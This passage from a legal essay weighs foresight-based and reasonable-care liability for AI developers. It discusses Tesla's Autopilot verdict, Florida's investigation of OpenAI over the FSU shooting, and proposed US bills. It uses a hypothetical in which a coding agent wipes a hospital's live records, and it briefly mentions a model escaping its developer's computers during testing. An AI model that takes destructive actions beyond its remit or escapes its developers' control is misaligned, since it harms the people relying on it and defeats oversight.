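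The foundation argues that Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct comparable to criminal manslaughter, and that the law rules them out if a manufacturer meets industry standards or takes steps to reduce the risk, or if someone else is mainly to blame. It cites Chrysler v Wolmer (1986), in which the Florida Supreme Court found no wanton disregard for life because Chrysler had tested and modified the car. It also relies on Tesla v Banner (2025), in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. If the foundation is right, D's careless tests could still protect it from punitive damages. A might escape them too, despite having seen the risk, if its competitors released their agents with similar safeguards. But the argument about industry standards is weaker than the foundation suggests, because one of the federal decisions it cites treats compliance as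 evidence against punitive damages without holding that it is decisive on its own.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla. They want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, about $128 million. The foundation's fallback is a one-to-one ratio, about $43 million. Until the court rules, the award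 shows that a jury may punish a company for how it designed or sold an automated system, but it does not settle what the company must have foreseen.

### Crimes and the Florida State University shooting

Some of the crimes an AI company might face in England do not depend on either Cunningham or Caldwell recklessness. If a company's product kills someone there, the obvious charge is corporate manslaughter, under a 2007 Act. The prosecution must prove a gross breach of a duty of care, meaning conduct far below what could reasonably be expected, and that the way senior managers ran the company's activities was a substantial part of that breach. It does not have to prove that anyone at the company foresaw the death, so B could be guilty even though it was not reckless under Cunningham.

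The most serious criminal inquiry into an AI developer so far is in Florida. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five others at Florida State University. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI, which he soon expanded into a criminal one. His office alleges that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about firearms, ammunition, and when and where the campus would be busiest.

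In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, the lawyers Ramsden and Loring (2026) identify OpenAI's state of mind as the main obstacle to a prosecution. They ask whether the company intended ChatGPT to facilitate crime, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks. They suggest that wilful blindness might be enough but inadvertence might not. On this view, a company in E's position could be guilty while one in B's could not. Uthmeier's office has demanded OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, covering March 2024 to April 2026. Ramsden and Loring think the office is looking for evidence that people inside the company knew of the risk.

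The outcome would depend on the charge as well as the evidence. Uthmeier's office has cited a Florida law that treats anyone who aids or abets a crime as equally responsible for it. Florida courts generally require the helper to have intended the crime to happen, so recklessness of either kind about whether users might plan attacks would not be enough.

Manslaughter by culpable negligence would fit a careless company more easily. Florida's standard jury instruction describes conduct that the defendant "must have known, or reasonably should have known" was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. The words "reasonably should have known" set an objective test, so a company might be guilty without having foreseen any deaths, although its negligence must also be gross and show utter disregard for safety. This undermines the comparison with manslaughter in the foundation's brief for Tesla,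 because manslaughter in Florida does not require actual awareness of the danger. Prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI caused the deaths, which would be difficult when someone else deliberately fired the gun.

Eugene Volokh, an emeritus law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told A&E Crime + Investigation in February 2026, before Florida began its investigation, that criminal punishment of AI companies was very unlikely (*Can AI Companies Be Held Liable for Crimes Their Users Commit?*, 2026). He could imagine a case based on gross negligence or recklessness, in which someone knew of a risk and "acted in a grossly unreasonable way and ignored it", but he thought most prosecutors would be reluctant to bring one. His example includes actual knowledge of the risk, so it would cover A but not B. Uthmeier has been less reluctant than Volokh expected most prosecutors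 to be, though an investigation is a much smaller step than a charge. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* described the investigation as ongoing in September.

Survivors and relatives have sued OpenAI for compensation. One survivor brought a federal claim against the company and more than a dozen affiliates in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In response to one of the suits, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third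 Party' Crime*). The Law360 reports do not record a ruling on these arguments.

The claim that OpenAI "could not have known" is stronger than a claim that it did not know. OpenAI needs the stronger claim in a negligence case, because a company that did not know of a danger can still be liable if it should have known. In a prosecution that required conscious disregard, OpenAI could defend itself by arguing only that it did not know. Both arguments depend on how specifically the court describes the risk. OpenAI may well have been unable to predict this gunman's plan, but it is much harder to argue that nobody could have predicted that some user would ask a chatbot for help with a shooting.

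Florida filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and did too little to protect minors. In September a federal judge returned the case to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would restrict OpenAI's future conduct, whereas the criminal investigation concerns what the company knew.

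On 8 September Uthmeier also proposed a law that would let prosecutors seek criminal penalties against companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. It would apply to businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system, including any that in practice decide how to design, train or release it or how to set its safeguards. A court could fine a guilty company, make it pay the victims, order monitoring of its conduct or suspend its activities in Florida. The attorney general's office did not release the full text or specify what prosecutors would have to prove about the company's knowledge or intent, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

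That omission leaves the proposal's reach almost entirely open. As CBS News described the plan, a company would be liable for a crime involving an AI product if it owned, controlled or distributed that product. If the final bill requires nothing more, it will create strict criminal liability, and even C could face penalties if a criminal used its agent in a way that careful testing had not revealed. If the bill required conscious disregard, B, C and D would not be liable. A Caldwell test would make B liable, and a gross negligence test might make both B and D liable. Florida's legislators cannot take up the proposal before their next regular session, in March 2027, unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session.

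## The case for liability only when the developer foresaw the risk

Most defenders of the Cunningham test accept that a careless developer should compensate the people it injures, whether or not it foresaw the injury. But they oppose punishing anyone who did not know they were taking a risk, whether by criminal conviction or by an equivalent such as punitive damages. In the hospital example, they would allow punishment of A and E, while B and D would owe the patients only compensation for negligence.

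### Lord Bingham's reasons in R v G

The leading judicial statement of this view is Lord Bingham's judgment in R v G (2003), which gave four reasons for overruling Caldwell. The first was that, as the Law Gazette reports it, the prosecution of a serious crime should have to prove that the defendant's "state of mind when so acting was culpable", and not simply that he caused harm. In Lord Bingham's view, a person who knowingly takes an obvious and significant risk of injuring others is clearly blameworthy, but one who creates the same risk without perceiving it is "not clearly" so. He also counted deliberately closing one's mind to a risk as culpable, so his principle covers E as well as A. The word "clearly" makes the principle easier to defend, because he had to show only that thoughtless people's blame is too doubtful to support a conviction for a serious crime, not that they are never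 to blame.

Lord Bingham's next reason was that Caldwell could produce obvious unfairness. The trial judge regretted having to tell the jury to ignore the boys' ages, and Lord Bingham thought this direction had offended the jurors' sense of fairness too. According to the Law Gazette, the House of Lords considered it neither moral nor just to convict a defendant, "least of all a child", because someone else would have seen a danger that he did not.

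This reason applies poorly to an AI company. R v G concerned children who might not have seen the danger even if they had stopped to think. Lord Steyn thought the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child was enough on its own to justify reconsidering Caldwell. Crosby cites Metcalfe and Ashworth's observation that R v G had a narrower focus than Caldwell because the House had to consider the liability of children, and asks whether Caldwell would have survived if the defendants had been adults. Another commentator, Kimel, suggested that Caldwell might have survived if Lord Diplock had exempted people incapable of foreseeing the risk. B's engineers were capable of foreseeing it, because they know what a deletion command does and would have seen the danger within minutes if anyone had asked them. Convicting B would also be unlikely to offend a jury. Crosby warns that the subjective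 test can itself weaken public confidence in the courts, because jurors must acquit a defendant who could and should have foreseen the harm but did not.

The House of Lords could have kept Caldwell for adults and made an exception for children. It changed the law for competent adults too, because it thought that exceptions for youth and other incapacities would lead to more arbitrary distinctions. But a legislature writing a rule for AI developers would not have to decide how to treat eleven-year-olds, so this reason for a single test is much weaker there. B therefore has to rely on the general principle that serious crime requires a culpable state of mind.

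Lord Bingham also gave weight to reasoned criticism of Caldwell by leading scholars, judges and practitioners, though he did not think hostile articles were enough to overturn a decision. Williams had written that almost everyone deplored the Caldwell direction, particularly in cases like Elliott, and he called the girl's conviction in that case scandalous. The criticism shows that the test worked badly for the people charged under it, who included children and a girl of limited intelligence but no technology companies.

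The last reason was that Lord Diplock had misread the Criminal Damage Act. Lord Edmund-Davies had made this argument in his 1981 dissent in Caldwell. He argued that, whatever the dictionary said, "reckless" had acquired a technical meaning among lawyers well before Parliament passed the Act. Crosby notes that Lord Edmund-Davies cited a 1970 definition by the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform, under which a reckless person knows that there is a risk. Lord Bingham said that he might have left a harmless misreading for Parliament to correct, but that this one offended principle and was likely to cause injustice. The argument is strong as a reading of the 1971 Act, but it has no bearing on how a legislature should define recklessness in a new statute on AI.

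The dissent is more useful for AI where it considers what a defendant might say in his own defence. Lord Edmund-Davies thought that if a defendant says of a risk, "It never crossed my mind," a jury could not convict him of recklessness on those words alone just because the risk ought to have crossed his mind, although it might well find him negligent. If the defendant instead admits that he closed his mind to the risk, he seriously damages his defence, because nobody can do that without first realising that the risk exists. B's managers could truthfully say that the risk never crossed their minds, but E's could not.

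### Blame and choice

Lord Bingham asserted that people who do not perceive a risk are not clearly blameworthy, but he did not argue for it at length, as Williams did. Williams wanted to restrict recklessness to "the gravest type of unintentional conduct", and he supported this with an example from his own life. Many years earlier, while preoccupied on a quiet road, he had flung open his car door without looking. Nobody was passing. He wrote that if he had injured a cyclist he would have blamed himself bitterly, but he would not have been reckless, because he would have checked his mirror if the smallest risk had occurred to him. The memory made him more careful and more sympathetic to people who cause harm inadvertently.

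The preoccupied driver in the story has no ill will towards cyclists and no willingness to endanger them, and he does not need punishment to make him careful. Williams thought that even Cunningham's acquittal had probably done little social harm, because the injury was a freak occurrence that he was unlikely to repeat. The point about ill will also applies to B, whose managers may have cared a great deal about patients. The point about punishment applies less well, because a company that sells a new model every few months can repeat the same kind of oversight with each release, and its first mistake may injure far more people than a car door would.

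Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, two American legal theorists, offer a stricter argument that does not depend on whether punishment would do any good. They are retributivists, who believe that the state should punish people only as much as they deserve. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, reviews their book *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with contributions from Stephen Morse, and reports that they would always require conscious awareness of the risk. Jotwell, a journal of legal book reviews, quotes their central claim, that we cannot be "morally culpable for taking risks of which we are unaware". The argument has four steps:

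1. A person deserves punishment only for something that was within his control.
2. A person controls whether he takes a risk only if he is aware of the risk when he acts.
3. A negligent person is unaware of the risk when he acts.
4. A negligent person therefore does not deserve punishment for taking it.

The third step is true by definition, at least for negligence of B's kind, and many people would accept the first. The argument therefore depends on the claim that control requires awareness. *A Comment on Alexander, Ferzan and Morse* (2009) explains their reasoning that, at the critical moment, the person cannot control the failure to notice and the criminal law cannot influence it. In one of their examples, two parents leave a small child in the bath, meaning to come straight back. Dinner guests distract them, they forget, and the child drowns. Once they have forgotten, nothing prompts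 them to go back, and they cannot decide to remember something that is not in their minds.

*Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck* connects the argument for requiring foresight to the principle that "ought" implies "can". If someone could not have acted differently, it cannot be true that he ought to have. One reply is that a person who could not have noticed the danger at the last moment may still have been able to prevent his own ignorance earlier. On this essay's account, his lack of awareness follows from "his earlier choice not to pay as much attention" as other people would want.

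Defenders can answer that the earlier choice was culpable only if the person realised at the time that it was risky. If he did, he was already reckless; otherwise, the same problem of unawareness arises for the earlier choice. This is a good answer for the parents, who had no reason to think that they would forget their child. It helps B much less, because a company's inattention lasts for months, while its managers decide how many testers to hire, what the testers should look for and when to launch. If B's managers understood that a smaller testing budget made them more likely to miss something serious, they chose to run a risk, though a vaguely defined one. This vague awareness might not make B reckless in law, since Cunningham requires foresight of the kind of harm that happened, but it makes it hard to claim that B's ignorance was outside its control.

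Another reply is that a person can be culpable without making a conscious choice. In their chapter *Negligence*, Alexander and Ferzan describe this view as holding that a person is culpable for failing to notice a risk that he had "a fair chance to perceive" if he had tried. According to Jotwell, their objection begins with an instruction to notice and remember things. No one could always obey it, because everyone constantly forgets or overlooks something that affects other people's safety. That is true, but the instruction could be limited to obvious dangers in work that people have taken on. A company could also obey it more easily than a distracted parent, because it can employ someone full-time to notice dangers. Jotwell's reviewer found the book valuable as a thought experiment but was not persuaded that punishment should depend entirely on culpability.

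The inference from "did not choose" to "not culpable" is therefore doubtful for companies, even if it is sound for some individuals. *Negligence and Culpability*, an essay written against Alexander and Ferzan, distinguishes being blameworthy for an act from deserving to suffer for it, so a negligent person might reasonably be blamed without deserving punishment. A defender of the foresight test could accept this and say that B deserves public criticism and should lose customers, but that the state should not convict it of a serious crime. This weaker claim is close to what Lord Bingham said, and it is easier to defend than the claim that B did nothing blameworthy.

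A legislature could require foresight without adopting the rest of the retributive theory, which has some surprising consequences. Alexander and Ferzan argue in *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* that negligence is not culpable and that the results of an act do not affect culpability. On that view, A was as culpable on the day it released its agent as it was after the hospital lost its records, and it would deserve the same punishment if no accident had happened.

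### Unpredictable abilities and fair warning

AI developers can also argue, as someone who lights a fire cannot, that they often cannot predict what they are making. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) points out that a model's average error falls smoothly as developers increase its size and training data, but particular abilities can appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects examples, including arithmetic problems on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did much better. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress looked gradual when answers earned partial credit. Even so, a developer can foresee a gradual improvement only if it has thought to measure that ability.

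If specialists could not have predicted that a model would learn to do something dangerous, it would be unjust to punish its developer for failing to predict it. But the developer can still test the model after training and before selling it. C did this competently and would have escaped liability even under Caldwell, whereas B did not check. The surprising abilities of new models are a reason to test them more thoroughly. Crosby makes a similar point about inexperienced people, who might take more care because a situation is unfamiliar to them.

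B's argument from unpredictability is stronger when combined with the problem of hindsight. After an agent has wiped a hospital's database, the danger seems obvious. Jurors know from experience how fire behaves, but they have no such experience of coding agents to help them judge how obvious the danger seemed before the accident. They might convict B for missing a danger that most of its competitors also missed. Crosby, who favours a more objective test, concedes that it lets social and political judgments into the verdict, so different juries may decide similar cases differently. She says the same worry about certainty and consistency led the Victorian Criminal Law Commissioners to prefer a subjective approach.

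Companies also need to know in advance what the criminal law forbids. The Cunningham test gives them fairly clear warning, because managers know what their own engineers have told them. Once an engineer reports that the agent can delete live data, the managers know they will have to justify releasing it. They still do not know what justification a court would accept. Williams thought that whether a known risk was unjustifiable was much the same question as whether a risk was unreasonable in negligence, and "perhaps entirely the same". A's managers might honestly believe that the agent's benefits outweighed the danger and find out at trial that the jury disagreed. The foresight test therefore gives B more certainty than it gives A.

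Gross negligence, the usual compromise, gives less warning. Williams asked whether negligence is made gross by the size of the possible harm, its probability, or some combination of the two, and he thought nobody could say in what proportions to combine them. He also observed that courts are very ready to call any negligence gross when life is at stake. That is a serious concern for the developer of a powerful model, because even a small, understandable mistake may endanger many lives. A conviction would brand the company a criminal, and if the offence also applied to individuals, its managers might go to prison for a risk that had never occurred to them.

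### Compensation and liability shields

Most of these arguments support requiring foresight for crimes and punitive damages, but not for compensation. This is a problem for recklessness shields such as the one in Illinois's SB 3444. A developer that loses such a shield is in the same position as any other company, and victims must still prove their case to be compensated for their injuries. Someone who accepts that negligence is enough for compensation cannot object that the developer never chose the risk. Anat Lior, an assistant professor, told Fortune that "intentional or reckless" is not a common standard of care for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities.

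Compensation for a catastrophe is large because the injuries are large. Shielding developers from liability would leave the loss with the patients and their families, who did not choose the risk either and had less chance of discovering it. A company might object that paying the compensation could bankrupt it, and that bankruptcy is as severe as any punishment. Legislators could address this by capping developers' liability and requiring them to carry insurance, as the United States has done for nuclear power plants since 1957.

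The public reasons for these bills have had little to do with blame. In Illinois, OpenAI spoke of a coordinated approach to safety and did not publicly argue that developers should be liable only for the dangers they foresaw. Senator Lummis presented the federal RISE Act as a way to give developers predictable standards while keeping doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for their own advice. Keeping professionals responsible is a better reason than SB 3444 had, because a patient harmed when a doctor relies on a faulty diagnostic tool may still be able to sue the doctor even if the developer is protected. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would often have nobody else to sue but the attacker, who is unlikely to be able to pay.

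### What to do about developer B

The most obvious objection to the Cunningham test is that it lets B escape punishment for never looking for the risk. Crosby argues that a test based only on foresight misses people who are so callous towards others that they never consider how their actions might affect them. The Cunningham test also gives E's managers reason to wish that their engineer had never warned them.

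Williams considered changing the definition to meet this objection. Under his proposal, a person would also be reckless about a risk if he "does not believe that there is no such risk", so only a positive belief in safety would excuse him. Someone who signs a statement without knowing what is in it has no belief that it is true, so he would be reckless about whether it was false. A driver who opens his door without thinking believes, however foolishly, that it is safe, so he would not be reckless. B's managers would resemble the driver if they assumed that the agent was safe because earlier versions had caused no trouble, and the signer if they released it with no opinion about its safety. Williams preferred the ordinary subjective test and offered this version only as a way out of the political impasse over Caldwell. He doubted the Caldwell gap because he thought that thoughtless people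 readily assume they are safe. If so, B would probably not often be reckless under his proposal.

A more promising reply is to leave the definition of recklessness alone and impose a separate duty to test. The law could require developers to run certain tests before releasing a coding agent and make skipping them an offence. One test would have to use a system where the agent has the same permissions it would have at a customer's site. B's managers would then face punishment for failing to test, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the penalty could reflect that failure instead of the patients' injuries. This largely respects the principle that people should answer for their choices, because a company that knows about a required test can choose whether to run it. The duty would also apply to D, whose practice system did not allow the agent to delete files.

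Such a duty is useful only if a regulator enforces it and keeps the list of tests up to date. Fortune pointed out that SB 3444 required companies to have a public safety plan but included no way to enforce it. A fixed list would also miss any danger the regulator had not thought of, and B would again go unpunished if the agent failed in a way that was obvious but not on the list. Legislators could fill that gap with a general duty to look for serious dangers, but they would have to say how careful the search must be, and the natural standard is the care a reasonable developer would take. Some traditional caution about punishing negligence already allows for such a standard. Crosby cites a 2000 Home Office review of sexual offences, which acknowledged a reluctance in criminal law to use negligence for very serious offences "unless there is a clear responsibility or duty of care" that the defendant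 has breached. A company that sells an agent with the power to delete a hospital's records arguably has such a responsibility already.

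## The case for liability when a reasonable developer would have foreseen it

Lord Diplock defended the Caldwell test by arguing that failing to think about an obvious risk can be as blameworthy as knowingly running it. He had in mind people who fail to think because of rage, excitement or drink, which do little to excuse setting fire to a hotel. He also thought it impractical to make guilt depend on whether the danger had briefly occurred to the accused, because he doubted that a jury could be sure. Only the accused knows what went through his mind, and he may not remember it accurately once he has calmed down or sobered up.

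The moral argument applies fairly well to developer B, because a race to market would explain its managers' inattention without excusing it. The practical argument is weaker for companies than for an angry arsonist, because companies keep emails and test results that may show what their managers knew.

Lord Diplock was wrong to treat every cause of thoughtlessness alike. His test therefore classed the girl in Elliott v C as reckless, though she would not have seen the danger however long she had thought about it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Antony Duff both argued that people can deserve blame for a risk they never noticed, but their reasons would not apply to her.

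### Blame without foresight

In *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility* (1961), Hart argued that it can be fair to punish someone for negligence even if the danger never entered his mind. Calling someone negligent also means that he failed to take a precaution he should have taken. Hart thought that lawyers who refuse to punish negligence miss this, because they see only a blank mind and conclude that punishing it is as unfair as punishing a pure accident. He proposed that a court ask whether a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken the precaution, and then whether this defendant, with his own mental and physical capacities, could have taken it. If the answer to both questions is yes, punishment is fair because the defendant had a fair opportunity to obey the law.

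If courts considered the defendant's own capacities, as Hart suggested, the defendant in Elliott would have been acquitted, but this would not help B, whose engineers could easily have seen the danger. A company with nobody on staff who understands how coding agents fail can hire someone who does or postpone the sale.

Hart suggested that negligence is gross when the neglected precaution is so simple that even people of limited ability could easily take it. Adding a prompt that asks the user to confirm a deletion is that simple, but testing for an obscure interaction between two pieces of hospital software is not. Alexander and Ferzan's objection that nobody can notice everything does not defeat this test, because it requires only such simple precautions.

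Duff's account, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), depends more on what a person's inattention reveals about him. What people notice depends partly on what they care about, so a failure to notice can show indifference. In one of his examples, a bridegroom misses his wedding because he is in the pub and has forgotten it. He could not excuse himself to the bride by saying he never decided to stay away, because his forgetting shows how little the wedding mattered to him. Duff calls this attitude practical indifference, and he judges it by how people behave, whatever they feel.

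This makes the idea easier to apply to a company, which has no feelings but does decide how to spend money and assign staff. Suppose B employed forty people to make its agent faster and nobody to find out what it might destroy. That would be good evidence that patients' safety did not matter to B. If B instead had a large, serious safety team that missed this one failure, the omission would look more like an ordinary mistake. The girl in Elliott missed the danger because of her age and limited understanding, so she showed no indifference to the owner of the shed.

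Hart and Duff could disagree about D, which tested its agent on a practice system where deletion was impossible. D could easily have asked the hospital how its computers were set up, so it meets Hart's conditions for punishing negligence. For Duff, it would matter why D did not ask. A company that ran a token test to satisfy its lawyers is indifferent, but one that worked hard and made a foolish assumption may not be. Duff's view therefore supports extending recklessness to some thoughtless companies, while Hart's supports punishing negligence itself, at least when it is gross.

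### The standard of care for AI developers

A claimant can win compensation in negligence by showing that a developer fell below the standard of a reasonable developer, without proving either kind of recklessness. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that this standard would be the same for an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert doing the same work. Both would have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller knows, and neither could plead ignorance of a commonly used technique. Following industry practice would not be enough if the whole industry took too few precautions. But a developer would not have to adopt research not yet established in practice.

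A hobbyist who lacks the skill might be unable to meet this standard, just as the girl in Elliott was unable to meet Lord Diplock's. That is easier to accept when the hobbyist has to pay for damage than when he is convicted of a crime. A legislature that made it a crime to breach Choi's standard would need to add Hart's question of whether the defendant was capable of meeting it, but that would rarely help a company with hundreds of engineers.

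Choi thinks it is hard to decide what is reasonable when specialists disagree. He points out that the US government, in its main framework for managing AI risks, leaves many choices to human judgement and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure risk. He therefore thinks that "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers, is arguably a better fit for AI. Under that standard, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice, and they may follow a respectable minority school of thought.

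Under a customary care standard, D might owe the patients nothing if most developers, like D, tested their agents on practice systems with no power to delete files. Choi's partial answer is that courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices without expert evidence. A reasonable care standard addresses the problem more directly because it allows a court to find that an entire industry has neglected a cheap precaution. Customary care is more attractive where competent engineers disagree about which precaution works.

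Choi is unpersuaded when a company that released a volatile system without proper controls says it could not foresee how its model would behave. In negligence, a developer need not have foreseen the precise way an injury would happen, as long as the general nature of the harm was foreseeable. It would be enough that an agent able to run commands might foreseeably destroy something its user needed, even if B could not foresee that routine maintenance would lead its agent to erase this hospital's database.

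Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, reach an objective standard by a different route in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what the person who caused the harm intended or knew. Present AI systems do not have intentions as people do, so a company that replaced an employee with a program might escape rules that would have applied to the employee. Ayres and Balkin want the law to judge AI systems by objective standards of behaviour, which in practice means holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use them to standards such as reasonable care.

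Ayres and Balkin's argument is strongest against rules that look for a guilty mind in whoever performed the harmful act. If a hospital technician deliberately wiped the database, a court could ask what he intended, but it cannot usefully ask what the coding agent intended. It can still ask what the agent's developer knew, so it can apply Cunningham to B's managers without attributing any thoughts to the software. They have shown why the law needs some standard for the humans behind an AI system, but the choice between foresight and reasonable care has to rest on other reasons.

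### Ramakrishnan and the malfunction rule

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who also teaches law at Yale, gives several of those reasons in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which defends negligence as the main basis for compensating people harmed by foundation models. He says most scholars of AI liability have preferred a stricter standard, often with self-driving cars or medical devices in mind. A foundation model has far more uses, and it can cause harm before its developer has sold it to anyone. Thieves might steal it from a badly protected server, or it might escape from the company's own computers during testing. Product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, but the duty to take reasonable care can apply in all these cases.

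Negligence also allows a court to weigh a model's benefits to people who are neither its developer nor its customers. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely a chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the company must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, it may make the chatbot refuse far too often. It has more reason to give useful answers with sensible safeguards if it is liable only when its decision to answer was unjustified. He accepts that the fear of mistaken verdicts and legal costs will make companies somewhat too cautious even under negligence.

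Existing negligence law usually gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by a carelessly designed sales agent might recover nothing. Ramakrishnan would have courts draw on criminal law and the law on deliberate wrongs to give developers a duty to take care not to release a model that does things the law would forbid a person to do. In one of his examples, a model obtains intimate information about someone in confidence and then publishes it. The existing civil claim for publishing private facts requires recklessness, but under his proposal the developer would be liable for negligence. B would therefore be liable even if nobody at B had foreseen the harm.

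Ramakrishnan's other main proposal is that a claimant should be able to get the case to a jury just by proving that the model plainly malfunctioned and caused the injury. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence, though it would not have to. Ordinarily, a claimant must also offer some proof that the defendant was careless before a judge will let the jury decide. That can be expensive when the evidence concerns how a company trained and tested a complicated model. Independent experts are scarce, and many in the field have friends or financial interests at the large developers, or rely on them for access to models.

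Courts already allow a similar inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. Ramakrishnan offers two ways to define a malfunction: the model did something that would be a serious crime or civil wrong if a human did it, or it violated a clear expectation of safety held by its user or by other people. Wiping a hospital's live records during routine maintenance would meet the second definition, and probably the first if a human technician could only have done it deliberately.

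The inference is reasonable because a flagrant malfunction usually happens when the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. In the hospital case, the patients would not have to find out whether they were suing A, B or D before a jury could hear their claim. C could answer with its test records and expert evidence that its methods were sound. Ramakrishnan also considers a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it had not been negligent. Under that version, C might lose if it had tested carefully but kept poor records.

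One objection is that claimants would have less reason to investigate, so the public would learn less about how developers make decisions. Ramakrishnan replies that the first lawsuits over chatbots and suicide already contain detailed allegations about rushed safety testing at OpenAI. Claimants have a reason to look for such evidence because it can increase their damages. He also thinks it would be unfair to make an injured person with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit.

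The malfunction rule is well suited to compensation but would not justify punishment. A jury cannot use an inference that covers A, B and D equally to decide whether the company saw the risk, ignored it or merely tested badly. A claimant who wanted punitive damages would still need evidence of something worse than negligence. Hindsight is also a reason to prefer the milder version of the rule.

### Bills and criminal offences based on reasonable care

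The closest federal counterpart to these proposals is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would let people sue a developer in federal court if its failure to "exercise reasonable care" in designing an AI system or warning of its dangers harmed them. In a claim about warnings, they would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or "reasonably should have foreseen" it, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under this wording, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that none of its staff had thought of the danger.

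The bill also addresses unpredictable models by defining a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer therefore could not argue that an ability it never intended was not part of the design. Claimants would still generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A court could infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and the defect was at least part of the cause. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, but it concerns the product's condition rather than the developer's carelessness.

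But the AI LEAD Act also has a strict liability provision, under which a developer would be liable for a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people using or misusing it in a foreseeable way, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". C might have to pay under this provision. The Senate referred the bill to committee, and it was still a proposal when Ramakrishnan discussed it in 2026. A draft that Senator Blackburn's office summarised in March 2026 has the same main grounds of liability, namely defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and an unreasonably dangerous or defective product.

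Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September 2026. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

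The bill's duty of care may not be an objective standard, despite its name. Reuters, which first reported the terms, said the proposal would require companies to mitigate "known major risks". If the final wording covers only risks that the developer knows about, B will have no duty to deal with a danger it never considered, and the bill will be closer to Cunningham than to negligence. If it also covers risks that the developer ought to know about, B and D will both be liable for what they overlooked.

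Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The liability would be both civil and criminal, and would extend to the operators of AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which prosecutors would struggle to establish when an agent breaks into a computer on its own. If the bill's criminal penalties depend only on whether the limits were reasonable, a developer could commit a crime through negligence.

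Some other countries already punish negligence involving automated systems. Alice Giannini and Jonathan Kwik discuss France and Singapore in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (2023), a comparison of how criminal law deals with AI and self-driving cars. A French ordinance of 2021 makes a car's manufacturer criminally responsible if the car kills or injures someone while its automated driving system is in control and the manufacturer was at fault, which includes being careless or negligent. Under the French penal code's general rule on negligent crimes, liability depends on whether the defendant took normal care given its duties, skills, powers and resources. This is close to Hart's test because it depends on what the particular defendant was able to do.

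French law is also stricter with companies than with individuals. A person who contributes only indirectly to a death or injury is generally guilty only if the fault was serious, but a company can be guilty of ordinary negligence. This distinction fits the argument for treating B more severely than a distracted parent. Singapore's Penal Code has no special rule for car manufacturers, but anyone who causes death by a negligent act can be imprisoned for up to two years. The Code defines negligence by what a reasonable person would have done. The court can impose a longer sentence if the act was rash, so it can punish a defendant more severely for having seen the danger without acquitting one who did not see it.

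### Weil's case for strict liability

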